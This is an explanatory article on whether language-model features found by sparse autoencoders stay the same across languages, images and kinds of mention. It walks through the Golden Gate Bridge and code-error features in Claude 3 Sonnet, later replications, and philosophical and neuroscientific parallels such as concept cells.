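# Invariance of language-model features across languages, images and kinds of mention

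## What a feature is and how it is read out of a model

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how these networks work internally. Its researchers often split a model's internal state into features, components that each tend to respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge or an error in computer code. Some features respond to the same concept in many languages, in both prose and photographs, and in both abstract discussion and concrete cases. The AI company Anthropic reported features of this kind in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

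This constancy has two competing explanations. The model may hold an abstract concept that words and pictures express, or the feature may respond to surface patterns that happen to recur across the inputs. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how researchers extract a feature from a model, because a test can go wrong in several ways at that step.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the state after layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, is

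$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running total as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Its name is the residual stream, and the numbers in it at one token and one layer are the activations.

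Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide (Qian and Scherrer, 2026, *Language Defaults Before Content*). A 20-token sentence therefore produces 680 vectors, one per token at each layer, or about 1.7 million numbers. Attention carries information from earlier tokens into the vectors at later ones, so a feature can respond to the topic of a passage at a word that does not mention it.

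A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. Reading a model one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap.

For example, a plane can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the vector's projection is 1 onto that concept's direction and −0.5 onto the other two, so setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero and the strengths can't be recovered. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active together, and neither axis of the plane corresponds to a single concept.

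Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise without it. But the case against reading single neurons does not depend on superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared a random subset of the features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

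### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. Its task is to rebuild each activation vector $x$ from a few directions, chosen out of a very large set. The first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The decoder then adds up the features' directions $d_i$, each weighted by its strength, plus a constant vector:

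$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature and is weighted by $\lambda$. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions. The penalty also tends to push strengths too low even when a feature is clearly present. Newer designs avoid this by giving each feature a learned threshold (JumpReLU) or by keeping only the $k$ strongest features on each token (Top-k).

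A feature is one unit of this network, with a direction in the model's activation space and a strength on each token. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the number of features is its width. The network learns these features without being given a list of concepts to find.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million in use.

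Qian and Scherrer point out that manipulating features cannot affect the variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. A model may therefore share something between two languages even if the dictionary contains no feature common to both. Features also depend on the autoencoder's training, so a second dictionary for the same model, particularly one of a different width, can divide the same activations differently.

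Researchers can also change a feature's strength, which is called steering. They set the strength to a chosen value $c$ during a run by adding $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to the activation, then observe how the output changes. Ablation is the case $c = 0$. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

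A feature's firing does not show that it influences the model's output. Qian and Scherrer found that sparse features in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B clearly distinguished closely related output languages, but interventions at the last token of the prompt did not change which language the model wrote.

Work on languages and images also uses two related tools. A transcoder is a sparse network similar to an autoencoder, but it approximates an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs activations at one place in the model. An attribution graph, in the form developed in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), links the tokens of a single prompt, the active features and the model's output by how strongly each one contributes to the next.

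### How images enter the model

Many language models also accept images. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each, and a further layer projects these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream. In Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 4,096 patches, which the model averages down to 256 visual tokens. These join the text tokens in the sequence and pass through the same layers. The model learns to relate the two kinds of token by training on pairs of images and texts, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes for a model of this type. Since visual and text tokens are vectors of the same width in the same stream, an autoencoder trained only on text can run on an image without modification.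 Researchers can therefore test whether one feature responds to a concept in both modalities (kinds of input, such as text or images).

### Invariance, specificity and sensitivity

A feature is invariant if its response stays the same when the surface form changes but the concept does not. The surface form is how the concept is presented, including the words, script, language or picture. Whether invariance is useful depends on two other properties, specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something else. Sensitivity is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present.

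The table shows invented responses from feature A, which somebody has labelled "volcano", and from a second feature, B. Each number is the feature's highest strength on any token of the input.

| Input | Volcano present? | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The volcano erupted at dawn." | yes | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| "El volcán entró en erupción al amanecer." | yes | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 「火山が夜明けに噴火した。」 | yes | 7.9 | 3.0 |
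| Photograph of an erupting volcano | yes | 0 | 3.0 |
| "Her temper erupted at dinner." | no | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| "A rash erupted on his arm." | no | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| "El panadero abrió al amanecer." (The baker opened at dawn.) | no | 0 | 3.0 |
| Photograph of a bakery | no | 0 | 3.0 |

Feature A fires about equally strongly in all three languages but does not fire on the photograph. It fires on three of the four volcano inputs, a sensitivity of 75%. Three of the five inputs it fires on are volcano inputs, so its specificity is 60%.

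Feature B fires equally on every input, so it is perfectly invariant and has a sensitivity of 100%, but it carries no information about volcanoes. Only its specificity shows this. It is 50%, which is the share of volcano inputs in the table. Without the bottom four rows, both features would have a specificity of 100%, and B would look better than A because it is more sensitive and more constant. A test of invariance therefore needs inputs on which the feature should not fire, in every language and modality it compares. The table has no such input in Japanese, so A might fire on any Japanese text.

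Real dictionaries contain milder versions of feature B. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others track its part of speech. A feature of the first kind could easily look constant between a sentence and its translation, since both have a beginning and an end. When the researchers removed the directions these dense features span and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, far fewer dense features appeared, so they are not just noise from training. They reflect something in the model, though not the concept under test.

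Inputs on which a feature should be inactive vary in difficulty. For a volcano feature, text about a bakery is easy, while text about a rash that "erupted" is hard because "erupted" is a cue, a word that often accompanies the concept and could trigger the feature by itself. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions of features with both easy inputs, which are random texts on which the feature is inactive, and hard ones, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires.

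Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the proposed concept well, and weak ones matched it less well. A feature's specificity therefore depends on how strong an activation must be to count as firing, and a reported specificity figure means little without that cutoff.

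Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept, including texts that don't activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B whose descriptions scored 0.9 or more on a standard test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

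The failures do not seem to come from flaws in the new texts. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples. But the researchers had filtered out rare features and those that need a long context, which made up about four fifths of their original sample, and we don't know how common the problem is among the excluded features.

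### Labels are hypotheses

After training, a feature has a number but no name. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect passages on which the feature fires, often those where it fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Because there are thousands or millions of features, researchers usually have another language model compare the passages and write a short description. They may then score the description by having a further model use it to predict where the feature fires.

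Labelling a feature from the passages that activate it can miss exceptions, because those passages don't show where the feature fails to fire. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* a feature that fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but not on "state", which had its own feature. The first three words alone would suggest the label "words beginning with *sta*", and an expert noticed the exception only on seeing the two features side by side.

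In the same study, three experts checked the automatic descriptions of 16,384 features from one dictionary, and rated between 45% and 51% of the features well explained across their sessions. That range is rough because each expert gave a final verdict by hand on about a hundred features, and a considerably less accurate classifier extended those judgments to the rest.

Other labels fail when tested on new text written to fit them. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a feature whose published label mentioned coding syntax and web development. The feature did not activate on a sentence about web page buttons, written to match the label, but activated very strongly on one about libraries for the Dart programming language. For a second feature, GPT-5 had proposed the label "third-person singular present-tense verbs", but the feature did not activate on an ordinary sentence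 full of such verbs, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

These two cases were chosen to showcase a better labelling method, but the wider figures are consistent with them. One measure tests whether texts written from a label activate the feature. The default labels for Gemma 2 9B scored 21% and 28% on it in the two layers tested, and labels by GPT-5 scored 39% and 49%.

The film-title case matters for claims about abstract concepts because the feature's label was a general category, but its trigger was a single word. A label is best treated as a hypothesis about where the feature will fire and where it will not. Feature A in the table is labeled "volcano", but every sentence about a volcano in the table is also about an eruption, and so, loosely, are the two false alarms. A sentence about a volcano that has been dormant for ten thousand years would help show whether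 the feature responds to volcanoes or to eruptions.

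## The original finding in Claude 3 Sonnet

The idea that features stay constant across languages, images and kinds of mention became prominent through one study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Templeton and colleagues published on 21 May 2024 and posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. One of their examples is a feature that fires both on discussions of security flaws and on code that contains one. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the finding is now of historical interest as a result about models. The study remains useful because it shows in detail what checking one named feature involves.

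The researchers wanted to show that each feature they examined closely is specific and that changing its strength changes the output to match. Neither property is invariance, and the evidence on languages and images came from smaller, additional checks.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The study's best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, comes from its largest dictionary, which has 34 million features. It fires more strongly than any other feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", but the next four are also related to the phrase. One responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", one to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges (including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke"), and one to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Any of the five could be mistaken for a Golden Gate Bridge feature if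 tested only on that phrase. Two of them also respond in more than one language, although they track little more than a word and its translations.

To separate such candidates, Templeton and colleagues looked at what else activates the feature. Claude 3 Opus graded the feature's activations on the 0-to-3 scale, where 1 means the concept is only vaguely related to the text or appears far from the token where the feature fires, and 2 means it is loosely related to that token or appears near it. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

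To test the feature across languages, the researchers took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary on all six sentences. This is a demanding test because features for San Francisco or for bridges in general could have ranked first.

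Shared spelling can't explain the result. The Greek sentence writes out the English name in Greek letters, the Russian one translates it, and the Japanese and Korean ones do both. But the sentences have more in common than their subject, since all are encyclopedia openings that describe a bridge across the Golden Gate strait. The study reports no comparison sentences, such as the opening of the article on the strait or on another suspension bridge. Without those, the check shows that the feature activates on the right sentence in each language, but not that it stays inactive on similar sentences about something else.

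The feature also fires on photographs of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text, so the autoencoder could not have learned to link the word to the picture. The link must come from the model, which represents both along a similar direction.

Some features fire strongly on many images regardless of content, so to find the bridge feature from a photograph, the researchers first removed every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the strongest on an image of the bridge, ahead of two San Francisco features and one for landmarks and nature trails. A portrait is an easy negative control because it rules out features that respond to pictures in general, but not those that respond to large red structures or to water. The researchers also chose the example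 images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Later work on images has used larger and more systematic sets.

As a last check, the researchers steered the model by setting the feature to 10 times its highest value on the autoencoder's training data. They did this at every token of the input and left unchanged the part of the activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. The model began to identify itself as the bridge. Claude usually says it has no physical form when asked about it, as Anthropic noted in its summary of the research, but the steered model answered that it was "the iconic bridge itself", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public version, which stayed online for 24 hours.

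Interesting results usually required feature values outside the range seen in training. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and repeated a single token. Steering at 10 times the maximum shows that the feature's direction pushes the output towards the bridge, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at the strengths found in ordinary text.

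### The code error feature

The study uses negative controls most carefully for a feature from its smallest dictionary, which has about 1 million features. The researchers noticed the feature in a short Python function that adds two numbers, `left` and `right`, but misspells `right` as `rihgt` when adding them. The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling on. Several descriptions of the feature fit that observation, and each further input tested one of them.

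| Input | Does the feature fire? | Description it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| `rihgt` in similar C and Scheme programs | yes | bugs in Python only |
| "turn rihgt" in walking directions in English | no | misspellings of any kind |
| `1 / 0` in Python | yes | misspellings in code only |
| a Python function told to print a message −1 times | yes | misspellings in code only |

The prose example is the most informative because it has the same five letters in the same wrong order, but no coding error. In the last row, Python is told to repeat something −1 times, which prints nothing and raises no error, so the feature does not depend on the program being about to crash.

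In the larger body of text, the feature also fired on array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and plainly false assertions such as `1==2`. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all, since other features may cover other kinds.

These controls don't rule out the possibility that the feature responds to anything odd in code. For example, a function that misspells a variable as `rihgt` in both its definition and its use would look odd but run correctly. The study doesn't report testing the feature on such code. If the feature fired there too, the label "code error" would be too specific.

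Steering the feature in either direction changed how the model handled errors. With the feature set to 3 times its maximum, the model was given a correct program and produced a false error message about Python being unable to add two integers. With the feature set to −5 times its maximum, the model was given the program containing `rihgt` and predicted the output 3, as if the bug were not there, whereas without steering it correctly predicted an error. When the researchers added a new Python prompt to the end of the input, the negatively steered model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, although this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

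These results are stronger evidence than the bridge experiment. A feature that merely made the model write about errors could explain the invented message, but not so easily the correct sum. Still, the encoder never produces negative strengths, so this experiment too puts the model in a state it does not reach by itself.

### What the study did not measure

The researchers acknowledged that they did not measure sensitivity rigorously, and they suspected that many features stand for something narrower than their labels suggest. Their basic check on sensitivity was the six Wikipedia sentences, one per language. Tian and colleagues later found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries widen. The largest dictionary they tested had 1 million features, and the bridge feature comes from one 34 times as wide.

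Templeton and colleagues also hand-picked the four features that received graded specificity scores. They chose features with straightforward meanings and warned that these were not representative. They describe "many" features as multilingual and multimodal but give no count or proportion for either. Their survey of ordinary code features suggests that invariance has limits. Features for elements of Python partly carried over to Java, a related language, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The code error feature was the only concrete example the researchers had found of a code feature that spans many programming languages.

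*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post from soon after the study appeared, proposes an easy test: search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot how strongly the feature fires on each occurrence. Its author calls this a test of specificity, but it would measure sensitivity, because it checks whether the feature fires when the concept is present. The test would cover only English mentions of the bridge by name. Even so, a feature that often failed to fire on them would be hard to defend as a representation of the bridge.

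### The dispute over weak activations

A more serious objection in the same post is that the study named the bridge feature after its strongest activations, although features fire weakly far more often than strongly. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that strong activations made up less than 10% of the total, and possibly as little as 1%. By the study's own grading, the text at a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge.

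If somebody used the code error feature as an alarm and shut an AI system down whenever it fired, most of the alarms might be false. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would miss some real errors.

Templeton and colleagues offered five possible explanations for why weak activations are less specific. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature might fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. In either case, a weak activation would still carry some information about the bridge. It would be closer to noise if the autoencoder had failed to separate neighbouring features, or if features with overlapping directions were interfering with one another. Finally, the label might be slightly wrong, with the mistake showing mainly at low strengths.

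*Scaling Monosemanticity* treats the weakest activations as a minor concern, because the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. Rounding small activations down to zero can also improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. Weak activations also often keep some connection to the feature's label. For instance, the transit infrastructure feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, since the feature might be responding to an abstract idea of passage or just to the word "through".

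A case from text classifiers looks more like the second possibility. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle. Some of its weaker activations are on "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space, and on "enterprise" where it names an aircraft carrier rather than the shuttle *Enterprise*. Apparently, a feature's strong activations can track a concept while its weak ones track only associated words.

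Commenters on the blog post questioned whether counting activations is the right measure. Removing small activations damages a model's predictions less than removing large ones, so one commenter proposed weighting each activation by its strength. For example, suppose a feature fires on 90 unrelated tokens at strength 1 and on 10 tokens about the bridge at strength 20. The bridge tokens account for 10% of its activations by count, but 69% (200 out of 290) when weighted by strength.

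The same commenter agreed that weak activations can't be ignored, because later parts of the model may combine them with other features. If they do, someone who understands the bridge feature only at high strength would misread those combinations. The post's author suggested treating a feature as active only above about half its maximum, which would hide the noise. But nobody in the exchange knew how many tokens have any feature active at that level. If few do, the analysis would miss most of the model's activity.

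For tests of invariance, the objection matters most when a researcher counts any activation above zero as a success. A faint response to a Korean sentence about the bridge is weak evidence of invariance if most faint responses have nothing to do with the bridge. This is much less of a problem for the Wikipedia check, because the feature fired strongly and ranked above every other feature. Other tests need a cutoff that is chosen before looking at the results and applied equally to every language.

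### The same checks on an open model

Outside researchers cannot rerun the study because Claude 3 Sonnet's internals are not public. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated its main steps on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", did well. They wrote sentences to fit each of the four specificity grades, and the feature activated more strongly at each successive grade. It also activated on coffee words in an English passage and in German and Japanese translations checked by native speakers, although in English it missed specialist terms such as "ristretto". When they strengthened the feature, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

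Steering was less reliable in other cases. Turning a tennis feature up slightly changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a higher setting. Ronge and colleagues present such cases as examples, not as a measured failure rate.

Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", turned out to respond to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Steering alone did not expose the mistake, because the feature promoted the same letters it responded to. When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". If they had tried only prompts about drinks, the model would have avoided "coffee", which would have seemed to confirm the label. A Japanese passage about coffee would be a better test of this feature, since the Japanese word, コーヒー, does not contain those letters.

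## What constancy across surface forms can and cannot show

Every test of invariance works like the Japanese coffee passage: researchers change as much of the input as they can while holding the concept fixed, then check whether the feature still fires. If it does, the argument usually runs like this:

1. The feature fires on inputs about the concept in several surface forms, and not on comparable inputs about other things.
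2. Those inputs have nothing relevant in common except the concept.
3. A feature that responds in the same way to inputs with one thing in common is probably responding to that thing.
4. Therefore the feature probably represents the concept.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the search for other explanations. At least five are worth checking.

### Five rival explanations

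The feature may be a list of separate triggers, such as "volcano", "volcán", 火山 and pictures of glowing lava. This is an objection to step 3, because the triggers would need nothing in common except that they activate the same feature. A feature that is a list and a feature that represents a concept would both fire on every form in the list, so only new forms can distinguish them. Examples are a language that is rare in the training data, a description of molten rock breaking through a summit that never names a volcano, or a nonsense word that the prompt has just defined to mean "volcano". If the feature is a list, there is no reason to expect it to fire on any of these.

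Translations also preserve more than meaning. Names, numerals and punctuation often survive unchanged, so a sentence about the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 contains "1883" in nearly every language. Freiesleben (2023) describes a visual version of the problem in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of labelled images, a direction found with those images may represent the colour orange rather than basketballs. The remedy is to test the cue and the concept separately, for example with a railway timetable from 1883 and an account of an eruption that gives no date.

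A feature for geology would also fire on every volcano input. Testing the feature in each language on texts about related topics, such as earthquakes and glaciers, can show whether it is specific to volcanoes.

Another possibility is that the model converts other languages into the word meanings of one language, most likely English. The feature would then respond to the English meaning of "volcano", whatever language the text was in. This explanation implies a more abstract feature than the others do, since a word's meaning is already abstract. The distinction may make no practical difference for volcanoes, but it matters where languages divide meanings differently. English speakers "play" both football and the violin, whereas Spanish speakers use *jugar* for the game and *tocar* for the instrument, and *tocar* also means "touch". If a feature fires in Spanish text on both kinds of playing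 but not on touching, it follows the English grouping. German and French also use one verb for both kinds of playing, so this result would not show that the language is English.

Finally, the constancy may come from the autoencoder. The model might represent volcanoes in Spanish and Japanese text along two neighbouring directions, and an autoencoder with few features would represent both with one feature. Researchers can check this by training a second autoencoder with a different number of features, or by comparing the model's activations without an autoencoder.

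### Several routes to one property

Philosophers encountered the list problem long before autoencoders existed. Causal theories of mental content try to explain what a thought is about by what causes it. When someone sees a dog, light reflected from the dog forms an image on the retina, which triggers a state in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the question of why that state should be about the dog and not the retinal image, when both cause it.

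A round plate seen at an angle casts an ellipse on the retina but still looks round. From this kind of perceptual constancy, the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who based content on the information a state carries, concluded that visual experience represents the properties of objects, not those of the retinal stimulation. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes his conclusion.

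Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, notes that Dretske also considered multiple input channels in 1986. Suppose that the sight, smell or sound of a predator can each put an animal into the same state. That state reliably indicates that a predator is near, but not whether the animal saw, smelled or heard it. By the same reasoning, a feature that fires on English and Japanese mentions of volcanoes and on photographs of them carries information about volcanoes but very little about scripts or pixels.

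The standard reply is that the state does reliably indicate something at the sense organs, namely that this sight *or* that smell *or* that sound has occurred. Adding a fourth route would only make the disjunction longer. This is the philosophical version of the list explanation, and tests on familiar surface forms cannot rule it out, however many succeed.

Dretske therefore appealed to learning. An animal that learns keeps acquiring new routes to the same state, so no fixed disjunction matches the state over time, but the predator does. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, objects that this still does not allow for the state to be wrong. Dretske's argument also applies less easily to a language model whose weights no longer change, because its routes are in principle already fixed. But a prompt can introduce a new name for something, so the freshly defined nonsense word is a useful test.

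Aizawa describes an example from the philosopher Dan Lloyd's theory of representation, which does not rely on learning. A simple device called Squint moves forward only when two independent light detectors fire together. If each detector misfired once in 100 trials, both would misfire together only once in 10,000, so their agreement is strong evidence of light. An invariant feature, by contrast, activates in response to any one of its surface forms. If two routes to activation each misfired on 1 in 100 unrelated inputs, the feature would misfire on about 2 in 100. Responding to more surface forms therefore makes a feature more general but not more specific.

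Lloyd excluded disjunctions by stipulating that a state can represent only natural events, not arbitrary combinations of them. Aizawa argues that Lloyd's conditions for representation are still too weak and assign the wrong contents. Researchers make a similar assumption when they label a feature "volcano" rather than "any of these forty strings", and that assumption needs support from the feature's behaviour on new inputs.

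### When is a response a mistake?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. Suppose someone sees a fox in poor light, and it triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. The person has made a mistake if the state means *dog*, but not if it means *dog or fox*. A theory on which states are about whatever causes them gives no obvious reason to prefer the first reading, so it seems to leave no room for error.

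*Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, lists two immediate problems for the crude version of such a theory: some things that are not cats cause the "cat" symbol, and some cats do not. For a feature, the first is a failure of specificity and the second a failure of sensitivity. To measure either, we have to assume we already know what the feature is supposed to represent.

The scores for Feature A, the invented "volcano" feature from earlier, depend heavily on its label. As a volcano detector, it had a specificity of 60% and a sensitivity of 75%. Relabelled "eruption, literal or figurative", the same feature has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 83% (it fires on five of the six eruptions in the table). A label that listed the inputs on which the feature fired would score 100% on both measures but predict nothing about new inputs. Researchers therefore need to fix the label first and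 then count errors on inputs they did not use to choose it.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence, on which foxes trigger the state only because dogs do. The link from foxes would disappear without the link from dogs, but the link from dogs would remain without the link from foxes. Applying this to feature A would mean asking whether the feature would still fire on a rash that "erupted" if it had never come to fire on volcanoes, which is hard to find out without training another model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal for separating the causes that fix content from other causes has won general agreement.

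### Abstraction as tolerance of irrelevant variation

Even a genuine concept need not produce the same response to every instance. Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* starts from a puzzle in John Locke's account of general ideas. The idea of a triangle has to cover triangles with incompatible shapes, so it can't be a picture of any one of them. Mathematicians can define an abstract property by perfect invariance. The number of items in a set, for instance, stays the same regardless of counting order. But everyday categories such as chairs have no feature that all members share exactly.

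Buckner's alternative is a graded tolerance of "nuisance variation", differences that are irrelevant to the category, such as size, position and angle. A cat seen from the front looks more like a dog seen from the front than like a cat seen from behind. Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, which are used for image recognition, transform their input layer by layer until the two views of the cat are closer to each other than either is to the dog, though the two views need not become identical.

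This suggests a fairer standard for invariance than equal strength. A feature should fire more strongly on texts about its concept than on texts about other concepts, whatever languages they are in. Suppose a feature fires at 6 on an English text about volcanoes, at 3 on a Japanese one, and at 1 on texts about earthquakes in either language. Its response varies with language, but the concept matters more, so it meets this standard. If it fired at 4 on the English earthquake text, it would fail, because it fires at only 3 on the Japanese volcano text.

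What counts as irrelevant also depends on the task. The language of a question is irrelevant when a model works out what the question is about, but it matters when the model has to answer in the same language. So a feature that varies somewhat with language could still be part of a good abstraction.

Buckner's claim is also limited in that it concerns only how a system groups things. Buckner explicitly sets aside concepts in the stricter sense associated with Gottlob Frege, which require agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. Evidence that a network discounts irrelevant variation does not show that its categories meet those standards.

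### Concept cells in the human brain

The closest biological parallel is a group of neurons called concept cells. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and the same electrodes can record individual neurons. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients as they looked at pictures. In a first session, the researchers found pictures that activated a unit, which is either one neuron or a few whose signals could not be separated. In a later session, they tested the unit on several pictures of the same person or thing.

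Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. In 51 of these, the pictures of a particular person, building, animal or object stood out more clearly than any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people in that role. It also responded to her written name. Eight of the 132 units responded to both an individual and the matching name, but to no other name.

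In a larger study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name. *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* cites much higher shares, 72% and 77%, from two studies that tested for constancy across different depictions of the same concept. The studies differ in other ways too, but the share of invariant neurons depends on which surface forms a test includes.

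Neuroscientists do not conclude that each concept has its own neuron. Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons against this: some units responded to more than one individual, the recordings covered a tiny fraction of possible stimuli, and finding a picture that activated a unit so quickly suggests that each unit responds to several such pictures. A neuron famous for responding to the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) show a neuron that responds to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They interpret such responses as associations formed by experience, which they consider the building blocks of memory for events.

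Researchers generally don't think that concept cells do the recognising. Niediek and colleagues note that the cells typically respond 300 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appears, and think the person has consciously recognised it by then. They suggest that the cells point to knowledge stored elsewhere in the brain. Similarly, an invariant feature in a language model might indicate that the model has identified a topic, while most of the model's information about that topic is stored elsewhere.

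A neuron may instead respond to several categories because their pictures look alike. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, showed patients 500 pictures from 50 categories and used an image-recognition network to map how similar the pictures looked. Of 82 neurons that responded to several categories, 45 responded to categories that were close together on this map. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to a picture labelled "apple" when it looked like the indoor scenes with chairs.

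Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar account of responses to faces. They object that the study behind it showed each picture only once and set a low bar for what counted as a response. They add that similarities in meaning might explain the pattern equally well. Visual similarity also can't easily explain why a neuron responds to a written name, so the conceptual reading is stronger for neurons that do.

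One unit in the 2005 study bears on Fodor's problem. It responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had also identified as the Opera House. The unit appears to have followed what the patient took the building to be, as a representation should when someone makes a mistake. It might also have responded to both buildings because they looked alike, but that would not explain its response to the words "Sydney Opera".

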